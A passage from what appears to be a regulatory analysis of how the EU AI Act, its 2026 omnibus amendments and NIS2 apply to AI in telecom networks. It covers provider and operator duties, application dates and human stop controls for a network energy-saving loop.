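The provider has most of the duties. It must build in the oversight controls and protection against attack, document the system and assess whether it meets the requirements. The operator must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The operator must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a night-shift engineer is responsible for oversight but needs a manager's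 permission to press the stop button, the operator would have trouble showing that the engineer has the necessary authority.

An operator that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. An operator that adapts a supplier's model may become the provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces the article with the 2026 changes.

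Weekly retraining does not make the operator a provider if the supplier planned for it in the original assessment and documented its limits, because the change then does not count as substantial. Retraining outside those limits might count as substantial. Changing the model's purpose is more likely to make the operator a provider. For example, an operator that buys a model to forecast load and adapts it to decide when overheating equipment must shut down has given the model a safety function and taken on the provider's duties.

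The original supplier then has to help. Since the omnibus, this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers have a reason to say so in every contract, so an operator planning such a change should negotiate access before it buys.

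### When the duties apply

These are the dates in force as of December 2026, after the omnibus.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI, which the omnibus has since made less strict |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including safety components of telecom networks and the classification of emergency calls |
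| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III duties have been delayed by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. If a supplier sells the first copy of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. An operator could therefore install a model in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 14.

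It is unclear how this exception applies to a model that changes every week. New weights from the same training process may not be a significant change in design, but giving the model control over antenna settings as well as sleep probably would be. The exception also gives suppliers a reason to avoid improving an old design.

### What NIS2 covers when the AI is not high-risk

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to telecom operators whether or not their AI is high-risk. Operators must manage risks to their networks through measures such as access control, supply-chain security, incident handling and plans to keep services running. They must also give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

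Member states set the detailed requirements, according to the *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. EU-wide rules also cover some digital services, such as cloud computing and data centres, and matter to operators that sell these services.

For the energy-saving loop, NIS2 supports many of the safeguards described earlier, including narrow permissions and checks on suppliers' software. It can apply even without an attacker, because an authentic model that puts enough busy cells to sleep causes an incident affecting the service's availability. But NIS2 does not expressly require that a person be able to reject the model's decision or stop the loop. A regulator might infer this requirement from the duty to keep services running, although an operator could argue that automatic recovery is enough.

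### Duplicate rules or a missing safeguard

Telecom companies have pressed the EU to simplify its digital rules. *Connect Europe GSMA views on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), from two industry associations, asks for clearer data protection law with less administrative work. A similar argument applies to network AI. Operators already have to comply with NIS2 and answer to national telecom regulators, and suppliers have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act could make both document the same protections again. According to Modulos' *AI governance for telecom operators under NIS2 and the EU AI Act*, most operators would also have to deal with a new authority, because telecom has no equivalent of the rule that lets financial supervisors enforce the Act in their own sector.

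The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that complying with the AI Act had proved more burdensome than expected. The link to the Cyber Resilience Act should remove some duplicate work under Article 15.

The argument for keeping separate AI rules is that general security law does not guarantee that a human can stop an AI system. An operator could authenticate every user, sign every model and report every incident on time, yet have no working way to stop a model that makes bad decisions. Britain's telecom security code comes closer but does not guarantee that ability either.

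Article 14 adds a requirement that NIS2 does not expressly contain, so the supporters of separate rules are right on this point. Article 14 also allows a loop to act first and a person to intervene later, and the provider of a safety component under point 2 can assess its own system without an outside body. The Act therefore slows automation less than critics suggest. The paperwork may still delay a substantial change to a model, which is a problem if the new version fixes a fault.

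The Act's high-risk classification leaves out most network AI, but an operator can fill this gap by contract. The European Commission expects some companies to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when they are not legally obliged to. For an energy-saving loop, the contract could require the controls in Article 14 and add three things the article omits: a stop that works during a core outage, a time limit for the stop to take effect, and a test showing that every cell leaves sleep mode afterwards.
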